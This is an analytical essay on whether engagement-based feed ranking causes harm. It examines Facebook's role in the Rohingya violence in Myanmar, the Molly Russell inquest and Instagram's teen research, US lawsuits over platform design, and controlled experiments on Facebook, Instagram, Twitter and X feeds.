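Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) is the fullest argument that Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Amnesty concludes that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop between ranking and what users post. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, illustrates the plaintiffs' version with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws angry reactions, Facebook shows it to more people, and the user writes more conspiracy stories.

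Amnesty supports the argument with internal documents, many of them from the Facebook Papers. According to a 2016 company presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, and "our recommendation systems grow the problem". In a 2019 memo, employees wrote that they had compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

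The dates weaken some of this evidence. Facebook switched its feed to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, five months after the worst violence began, so the leaked tests of that formula cannot explain what people saw in August 2017. The 2019 memo also describes the platform after that change. The 2016 presentation predates the violence, but it covered people joining political groups in Germany rather than posts in a feed.

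Any claim about 2017 therefore has to rest on the older ranking system. By then, Facebook had been ordering posts partly by predicted engagement for years, and the Rohingya plaintiffs date the system they complain of to 2009. This system probably favored posts that made people angry, since the later documents describe a general tendency in how people react. How strongly it did so in Myanmar is unknown.

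The older system was also much the same everywhere, so the plaintiffs had to explain why it helped produce a genocide in Myanmar and not in, say, Denmark. They alleged that people in Myanmar had little experience judging online content. Decades of persecution and a military prepared to act on it seem at least as important. Ranking could have worsened a dangerous situation without being able to create one.

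### The military's own pages

For *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a United Nations body that collects evidence for prosecutions, examined what 43 Facebook Pages posted between July and December 2017. This period includes the 55 days before an armed Rohingya group attacked on August 25 and the army began its operations. The Mechanism concluded that the military had spread hate speech in a coordinated way. Meta removed all 43 Pages in August 2018, a year after the operations began.

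These Pages complicate both explanations. A popular Page would reach its many followers in a chronological feed too, so the wide reach of the military's posts does not by itself show amplification. But the network could also have exploited ranking, since accounts that like and share one another's posts make those posts look engaging.

Coordination also makes item-level moderation harder, as it did with Stop the Steal. Some of the military's Pages posed as fan or entertainment pages, so identifying them required finding out who ran them. A better Burmese classifier would have caught the worst posts, but the network could have kept posting milder ones.

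In September 2017, private chain messages also spread on Facebook Messenger, where no feed ranked them. Some warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and others warned Muslims that Buddhists were.

### Can the explanations be separated?

If weak moderation was the main problem, most views of harmful content should have come from posts that broke Facebook's rules. Reuters' examples fit this, although journalists looking for hate speech will naturally collect the clearest cases. If amplification was the main problem, hateful posts should have reached many more people than they would have under a stated baseline such as a chronological feed, including many who did not follow the accounts that posted them. Testing this requires records of how each post reached each viewer. Facebook has never published these records for Myanmar in 2017, and the UN mission regretted that the company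 could not even provide country-specific data on the spread of hate speech.

Better data would still not divide the blame neatly. Suppose a hateful post gets 1,000 views a day in a chronological feed and 3,000 in a ranked one, for as long as it stays up. (Real posts get most of their views early.) The total depends on both the feed and the speed of removal:

| | Removed after 1 day | Removed after 10 days |
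|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ranked feed | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Of the 30,000 views in this invented example, faster removal alone would prevent 90%, and a chronological feed alone would prevent 67%. These add up to more than 100% because slow removal and ranking multiply each other's effects, so the views can't be divided into a share caused by moderation and a share caused by ranking. Faster removal would also cut the views that ranking adds from 20,000 to 2,000.

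By this reasoning, ranking by engagement is most dangerous where moderation is weakest, and Facebook's moderation in Myanmar was very weak in 2017. This makes Myanmar, which critics of ranking often cite, a poor example of harm from permitted posts. Much of the documented material was prohibited, and competent item-level moderation would have removed it.

Facebook's rules probably permitted some of it, though. The 2014 Mandalay riots followed a false rumor, spread on Facebook, that Muslims had raped a Buddhist woman. Until July 2018, Facebook had not announced a policy of removing misinformation because it could lead to violence. When a rumor breaks no rule, the platform cannot use the left-hand column of the table, and ranking is one of the few things it can change.

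### The lawsuits

In 2021 a Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California on behalf of a proposed class, seeking at least $150 billion for negligence and a defective product. She had fled after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. A federal judge dismissed the case because she had sued after the two-year time limit.

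In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230. The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging the product's design, not its content. The judges said that matching users with posts is a publisher's work, even when nobody asked for the posts. They also rejected the complaint about poor moderation, because asking a platform to review users' posts "goes to Section 230's core". In that court, Section 230 therefore blocks claims based on either explanation of what went wrong in Myanmar, whether or not the explanation is correct.

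The judges also stressed that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts. Different treatment matters to the legal test, but the plaintiffs' account of how the hatred spread does not depend on it.

All three judges thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Two of them would no longer protect recommendations. The third, Judge Nelson, doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" under California law, so the claim might fail anyway. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman (2026) objects that promoting content is a central part of publishing. He also notes that the panel left the ruling on the time limit untouched, so the plaintiffs could win on Section 230 and still lose the case.

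The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the appeal, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). On November 1, the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026) did not list the case for rehearing. At this stage judges accept plausible allegations as true without testing them, so five years of litigation have produced no findings about how Facebook's feed worked in Myanmar.

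Meta has not paid the refugees any compensation. Responding to Amnesty in 2022, the company said it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military accountable and had voluntarily given data to the UN investigators. Its statement did not address the charge about ranking.

### How much the evidence can establish about cause

In March 2018 the UN mission's chairman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)). The mission was more careful in its written report, calling the role significant but adding that the extent to which Facebook posts and messages had led to real-world violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". Amnesty International presents its own report as a response to that call.

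Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "contributed" is partly a judgment about responsibility. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, a company that contributes to a harm should help to repair it, while one whose services are merely linked to the harm has a weaker duty. A company can contribute by making a harm more likely, and what it knew matters. The warnings Facebook received are strong evidence of what it knew. Amnesty's evidence does not establish the much stronger claim that fewer people would have died under a different ranking formula.

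Field investigations are good at showing what was on the platform, how long it stayed there, who posted it and whom the company ignored. They can link a specific rumor to a riot. They are much weaker at showing what would have happened otherwise. A survivor can describe how her neighbors changed and what they were sharing on Facebook, but she cannot know whether they would have shared it with a different kind of feed.

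The army's role makes the last step even harder. Soldiers did most of the killing, under orders that generals could have given without Facebook. Online hatred may have mattered more by drawing civilians into the violence, or by making the campaign popular enough that nobody in power tried to stop it. Evidence for either effect would have to come from Myanmar's public and officials rather than Facebook's records.

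Facebook's records could settle the narrower dispute about amplification. In 2018 Facebook said it was preserving the content of the accounts and Pages it had removed. If it also kept records of who saw those posts, investigators could count how many views of the military's 43 Pages came from followers and how many came from people Facebook had recommended them to.

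## Surveys, an inquest and trials: cumulative exposure on Instagram and Pinterest

In September 2022 a coroner's court in London had a partial record of what a 14-year-old girl from Harrow had seen in her feed. Investigators never obtained such a record for anyone in Myanmar. The girl, Molly Russell, died in November 2017 from an act of self-harm. Her father told the court he believed social media had helped to kill her.

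### The Molly Russell inquest

In the last six months of her life Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 were about depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. That is about one in eight, or more than eleven a day. The count covers only posts she reacted to, and it does not separate posts from accounts she followed from posts Instagram recommended. A solicitor for the family writes in Leigh Day's *A family's battle against the tech giants* that Meta disclosed only a fraction of the information about Molly's activity. The solicitor clicked through thousands of links and found the dark posts mixed in with others about celebrities, music, food and television.

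The evidence about Pinterest, where people save pictures to themed boards, showed more clearly what the company had chosen for Molly. She had saved 469 pictures to a board of mostly downbeat material and 155 to a more hopeful one called Stay Strong. Pinterest sent her emails with headings such as "10 depression pins you might like" and "new ideas for you in depression". Software probably filled in the topic from what she had saved, since it is hard to imagine a person typing those headings for a child.

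Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest ‘not safe’ when Molly Russell used site* reports that he described the emailed images as content "that we wouldn't like anyone spending a lot of time with", so his concern was the amount of exposure.

Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, defended the posts one at a time. The family's lawyer, Oliver Sanders, spent about an hour taking her through posts Molly had liked or saved, asking whether each one "promoted or encouraged" suicide or self-harm. Payne (2022), in *Posts ‘promoting’ suicide viewed by Molly Russell were safe*, reports that Lagone called them "by and large, admissive", apparently meaning that the people who posted them were admitting to painful feelings. She conceded that two of the posts broke Instagram's rules, and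 Mellor (2022) quotes her as saying that the company regretted this. When the coroner pressed her on whether the material was safe for children, she answered, "Yes, it is safe."

A rule like Instagram's can be defended because somebody who posts about despair may be asking for help, as Lagone said, and deleting the post could leave that person more alone. But this defence applies to people who write such posts, and the inquest was about someone who read them. When the coroner said it was surely important to know how the material affected the children viewing it, Lagone replied that there was no clear research.

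The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression "and the negative effects of on-line content". Walker's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) describes how the platforms' algorithms led, "in some circumstances", to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which the platforms selected without Molly asking for them. He thought the material had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

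English coroners must write such a report when they think action could prevent other deaths. The recipients, who here included the government, Meta and Pinterest, must reply within 56 days but need not do what the coroner asks. Walker listed six concerns, five of them about age or parents, including the lack of age checks and of separate platforms for children. The sixth was that algorithms provided content together with adverts. None mentioned binge periods. He also recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and the retention of material a child has viewed, which would give later inquests a fuller record. In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing new duties on platforms.

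### How much an inquest can establish

An inquest decides who died, and when, where and how. The law bars a coroner from deciding civil or criminal liability. The family's statement that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible", which Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly's Inquest* reproduces, therefore goes further than the coroner's conclusion. The coroner works on the balance of probabilities, and a cause counts if it contributed more than minimally. Walker's finding is therefore consistent with either a modest or a decisive influence, and it does not imply that Molly would have lived if her feed had been different.

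The court heard evidence about how the posts affected Molly. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist, said that the material would "certainly affect her" and had made her feel more hopeless. Sanders pointed to a note on Molly's phone containing the words "I just want to be pretty", which had appeared in a post she viewed two days earlier. The note is good evidence that at least one post stayed in her mind, but it can't show how she would have fared without the posts. An inquest also starts from a death, so its evidence leaves out depressed teenagers who saw similar posts and recovered.

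### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

Surveys can reach those other teenagers. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, summarizes each of the 19 internal studies on the subject in Haugen's 2021 disclosures. The most quoted finding, from a slide, was "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

The finding came from "Hard Life Moments", a November 2019 survey of 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 to over 65 in six countries. Respondents reported troubles such as loneliness, anxiety and poor body image, and some of those with a given trouble also said whether Instagram made it better or worse. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the survey's random routing left fewer than 150 teenage girls answering about body image. If 150 girls had answered and were a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere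 between 26% and 41%.

The slide also omitted that the girls who answered had said they were struggling with body image. If 40% of all teenage girls said the same (a hypothetical figure), then about 13% of all girls, rather than a third, would say that Instagram made things worse for them.

Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that struggling girls were more likely to say Instagram made things better than worse in 11 of 12 areas, all except body image. Facebook also annotated a second set of slides, from October 2019, to say that the study's methods could not support causal claims about social media and health. The researchers had held 40 focus groups with teenagers who had already reported problems such as low mood or poor body image, so complaints common to all the groups are weak evidence about teenagers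 in general.

Larger surveys among the 19 studies had similar results, which weakens the objection about sample size. In a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India, 37% of the girls said that other people's Instagram posts "often" or "very often" made them feel worse about their appearance or body. The figure for teenage girls was also 37% in a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries.

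A large sample does not fix the problem that these questions ask a girl to work out for herself what caused her feelings. She may blame Instagram because her friends and the newspapers do, or she may fail to notice an effect that builds up slowly. The same caution applies to the report in The Wall Street Journal (2021) that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

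Michigan Public (2021) reports that large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use have found few correlations with well-being. Odgers, who has published one of them, described the findings as "mostly null." But a null average effect can hide harm to a minority. In the October 2019 study, most teenagers said Instagram was good for their mental health, but those dissatisfied with their lives reported worse effects.

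### Project Daisy

One of the disclosed projects, Project Daisy, was a controlled experiment that hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the count on their own. For six weeks from November 14, 2019, Instagram gave a prototype to 12% of its monthly users and tracked their activity and the company's revenue. It also surveyed users in an A/B test before the change and again in the third and seventh weeks. The table shows younger users' average answers in week seven, apparently on a five-point scale, from about 2,700 people in each group.

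| Question about the past week | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

Daisy, which hid likes, was meant to make users compare their likes less. They did so a little less but felt no better. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* states that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but this claim seems to rest on their answers to a different question, whether hiding likes would make Instagram better or worse for them. Those answers are opinions about the feature. A later internal study found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2%.

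Hiding likes cost Instagram about 1.0% of its revenue (±0.9 points) and reduced comments by about 2%. Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended a launch in March 2020 but called it "a judgment call", partly because policymakers, the press and academics liked the idea. A later document also discussed blocking the launch for missing commercial targets. Instagram finally released the feature in May 2021, off by default. Facebook tested its own version in Australia and then dropped it. Teenagers there had reacted much as they did on Instagram, but teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users.

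*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reasonably criticizes leaving like counts visible by default, because the teenagers who compare themselves most would have to find the setting that hides them. Still, the benefits of hiding the counts were small, and some users liked seeing them. Daisy also left the ranking unchanged, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of seeing many dieting posts in a row.

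### "Eating disorder adjacent" posts

In a later study, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then grouped the teenagers by their answers and manually reviewed samples of the posts each group had seen over three months. Reuters obtained the internal document in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

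The researchers looked for posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, passed explicit judgment on body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Meta's rules did not ban this material. It made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, and 3.3% of those seen by the others. If everyone looked at the same number of posts, those 223, about a fifth of the teenagers, received 43% of this material. When the researchers counted a wider range of troubling posts, including ones about risky behavior, cruelty and suffering, the shares were 27% for the teenagers who often felt bad and 13.6% for the others.

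Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. If a teenager in the unhappier group saw 300 posts a day, 81 of them troubling, the tools would have caught about one. Meta had designed the tools to catch violations, and these posts were permitted. The researchers said that the company had only recently begun work on an algorithm to find such posts. The figure is the best measurement available of how much potentially harmful material item-level moderation can miss while working as intended.

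The difference in exposure is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote, "It is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings," because teenagers who already felt bad might have been seeking the posts out (reverse causation). If 223 teenagers disliked their bodies before they opened Instagram, lingered on posts about bodies and so got three times as many, Meta's study would have produced the same percentages even if the posts had no effect on anyone. A third factor could also explain the difference. For example, a girl who dances competitively might both worry more about her weight and follow more accounts that show a lot of bodies.

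Reverse causation would not rule out harm from the ranking system. Another of the 19 earlier studies noted that people who sought out eating-disorder content got more of it over time. If unhappiness draws a teenager to such posts and the feed then shows her many more, it matters whether the extra posts make her worse, but the later study cannot determine this. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, said it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The figures support the second part of that claim, in that vulnerable teenagers saw more such content.

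Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring how teenagers feel before the exposure and following them afterwards. A better method would be to take teenagers whose feeds already contain many of these posts, sharply reduce the posts for a random half, and ask everyone the same questions some months later. If the posts only reflected the teenagers' unhappiness, the two halves would give similar answers.

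### The American trials

American plaintiffs have had to persuade juries without such an experiment. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, identified in court papers as KGM. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She alleged that compulsive use contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts.

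CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta is to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's child exploitation laws. That case was about protecting children from predators, so it has little bearing on feeds.

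Kaley's lawyers built their case to avoid Section 230, which bars courts from holding a platform responsible for other people's words. The law would block a plaintiff's complaint that a post encouraged her to starve herself, whereas a complaint about videos that play automatically and repeated notifications concerns features the company built. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as shifting the legal target from content to design. Families have since made similar arguments against the makers of chatbots.

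The features Kaley complained of included recommendation algorithms, which do not fit this distinction well. A month later, in the Rohingya case, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar design argument about Facebook's recommendations. A California state court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but the two approaches are hard to reconcile.

The distinction also fits some harms better than others. If autoplay keeps a girl awake until 3 a.m., she loses the same sleep whether she is watching dieting videos or cookie recipes. But the fifteen-year-old with a hundred dieting posts in her feed can't explain her injury without mentioning what the posts were about, because a hundred cookie recipes would not have hurt her in the same way. The company can then reply that she is suing over content. A claim like the Russells' would face the same difficulty in an American court.

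The verdict shares some of the inquest's limits as evidence about cause. Jurors in a civil trial decide what is more likely than not for one person, and these jurors were not unanimous. Internal documents were important evidence at the trial. One reportedly read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Although this is strong evidence of what Meta wanted, it is weak evidence of what made Kaley depressed. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The trial tested its evidence in a way that the surveys were never tested, because both sides could call and cross-examine witnesses, and Zuckerberg had to testify.

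Kaley's case was a bellwether, a trial that lets both sides see how a jury responds before they settle or try thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 of those claims ended as hers did, the companies would owe $12 billion. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In July 2026 Meta appealed, challenging the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

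### Changes to Instagram

Meta described its changes in its reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022). It said it does not recommend everything it permits, because recommended posts come from accounts the user has not chosen to follow. A "Sensitive Content Control" limits how many permitted but sensitive posts Instagram recommends. Teenagers cannot choose the loosest setting, and new users under 16 start on the strictest. Anyone can switch to a feed of posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

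Only one of the changes in the letter responds to a run of similar posts. If a teenager dwells on one type of content in Explore, the page where Instagram recommends posts from accounts she does not follow, a notification encourages her to switch to another topic. Meta cites research suggesting that such nudges can work, but it gives no results for this one. The nudge also does not change the ranking, so a girl who dismisses it still gets the next dieting post. In March 2021, Instagram's own researchers had suggested the stronger step of adjusting the recommendation algorithm to steer people elsewhere after they seek out large amounts of fashion, beauty or relationship content.

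The study with 1,149 teenagers took place after these changes, and the unhappier group was still seeing a lot of troubling posts. Exposure might have been higher without the changes, so this doesn't prove they failed. Meta says it has halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram since July 2025, and it has promised to keep what minors see in line with PG-13 film standards. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* quotes Meta's figure that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions of its newer Teen Accounts. Some had no choice, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, but defaults clearly reach far more teenagers than a switch like Daisy's that they have to find.

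In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and four nonprofit groups called Instagram's safety measures for teenagers "woefully ineffective", according to Associated Press' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025). These critics and Meta mostly disagree about what teenagers see. To find out whether seeing less of the disputed content makes teenagers feel better, Meta could switch the topic nudge off for a random group of them, or give another group the stronger change its researchers proposed, and survey them all as it did for Project Daisy.

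## Independent experiments: what ranking does to users

Outside researchers have run their own trials of ranking. Most participants were American adults answering questions about politics, so the results apply only indirectly to the fifteen-year-old with the dieting posts. The trials address the more general question of how much a different ranking changes what people see and think.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

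The largest trial required Meta's cooperation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

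The two feeds were quite different. The figures below come from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feed | Change in chronological feed | Share of Instagram feed | Change in chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
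| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

The changes are relative, so content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.4% of a Facebook feed. Participants with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms. Their daily use was 37% above the average American user's, compared with 73% above for participants with the default feed, a difference of about a fifth.

The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in polarization on issues or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations (SDs) either way. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SDs is small, so the trial could have detected effects much smaller than that.

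Two companion trials on Facebook had similar results. In one, Guess and others removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, which fits what Facebook's own staff had written about reshares. These users' attitudes did not measurably change, but they knew less about the news, because reshares carry more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the other trial, which had 23,377 participants and cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

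### The dispute over timing

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. These changes also affected the control group's feeds, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the default. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of the effect using a separate Facebook dataset on views of news links. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

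The original trial had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, 68.8% more in the chronological feed). Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of this gap. As a rough estimate, suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts and the default feed 59. If the emergency changes had cut the default figure by 24% throughout the trial, the default feed would have shown about 78 without them, and the gap would be 22%. The changes probably covered only about seven of the thirteen weeks, which would make the gap about 32%. In either case, ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than chronological order.

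The 24% is uncertain too. It comes from a before-and-after comparison made while the news itself was changing, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original authors stood by their conclusions and replied that their results had always been a comparison with the ranking in use at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the company had announced them publicly but the research team had not discussed them much.

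The dispute leaves more room for doubt about polarization. If the emergency feed was milder than the usual one, leaving the usual feed might have changed people's attitudes more than leaving the emergency feed did.

### The dispute over scale

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) thinks the 2020 data are too noisy to detect small effects that might compound over time, a criticism he credits to Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham. Messing, a former Facebook researcher, had argued for the collaboration model the project used.

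The trial doesn't rule out a large cumulative effect, but it gives little reason to believe in one. If ranking by engagement added 0.01 SDs of affective polarization every six weeks, the trial would almost certainly miss it. Over ten years, without fading, that would add up to about 0.87 SDs, most of the 1.1 SDs by which American affective polarization rose between 1978 and 2020. But the effects of political messages often fade, and much of that rise came before social media existed. Messing also notes that affective polarization has fallen in Britain, Japan and Germany, where people use social media too.

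The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, similarly conceded when they announced the results that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might have been too short, the platforms might already have had their effect, or people might also have been getting political information elsewhere.

### Twitter, February 2023

Working without Twitter's help, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users over about two weeks for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Each person served as their own control, with both feeds drawn from the same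 moment.

Ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SDs), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people felt 0.17 SDs worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SDs.

The researchers also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 SDs higher overall, a tiny advantage given that ranking makes people spend more time on Twitter. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SDs lower than the chronological ones. If people's answers are a good guide to what they value, this is direct evidence that what they engage with can differ from what they value, at least in politics.

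Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward their opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want might therefore make feeds more pleasant but more one-sided. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about twenty, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform with a thousand candidates might find more civil posts from the other side.

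The researchers measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so we can't tell from the results whether those feelings lasted until the next day. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the same data to see which accounts ranking favored. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whatever the reader's own politics. In a politically balanced subset of participants, Elon Musk's account reached 179 people in the ranked feed and 94 in the chronological one. The right-leaning advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style, including how agitating the posts were. Ranking may therefore have rewarded behavior that was more common on the right, without using political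 leaning as such. But the analysis is correlational, and if Musk's attention depended on politics, controlling for it would hide part of a political effect.

### X, summer 2023: switching the algorithm on and off

In the Facebook trial, everyone in the chronological group had come from a ranked feed. X (formerly Twitter) let users choose either kind, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could study the switch in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. About 85% reported mostly or always using the assigned feed.

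The table compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed. Effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

| Outcome | Switched on (about 1,200 users) | Switched off (about 3,800 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
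| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on held negative views of the Trump investigations, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The average effects are modest and seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing.

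Noise alone does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12 SDs, which would have been easy to detect in a sample of 3,800.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27.3% against 21.5%), far fewer from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%), and somewhat more conservative content. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, these new follows changed that feed too. After seven weeks, conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the posts in their chronological feeds, against about 15% for people who had never switched.

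When someone who has used the ranked feed for years switches to chronological order, she gets something like the 24% feed rather than the 15% feed she would have had without the algorithm, because she still follows the accounts it introduced her to. Her opinions therefore have less reason to change back. The employee who argued in Facebook's 2018 presentation that ranking had changed what "friending" meant was describing a similar process.

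The explanation is plausible but rests on thinner evidence than the main result. The researchers could inspect the final feeds of only 599 participants. Also, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the ranked feed was the default. They were a little older and better educated, and they followed hard news more. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who dislike being steered by an algorithm might also react differently to it, and the researchers had no measure of that.

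If the explanation is right, the trial on Facebook and Instagram was narrower than many readers assumed. It tested whether removing ranking changes the attitudes of people who have used ranked feeds for years, but it could not test how ranking had affected them before the trial. Facebook's ranking may not have had such an effect. Facebook and X had different algorithms and owners, and Messing points out that Facebook's ranking in 2020 reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources.

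### Reranking hostile posts

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only where one kind of political post appeared. In a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents. As the feed loaded, a browser extension moved those posts down for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made users feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

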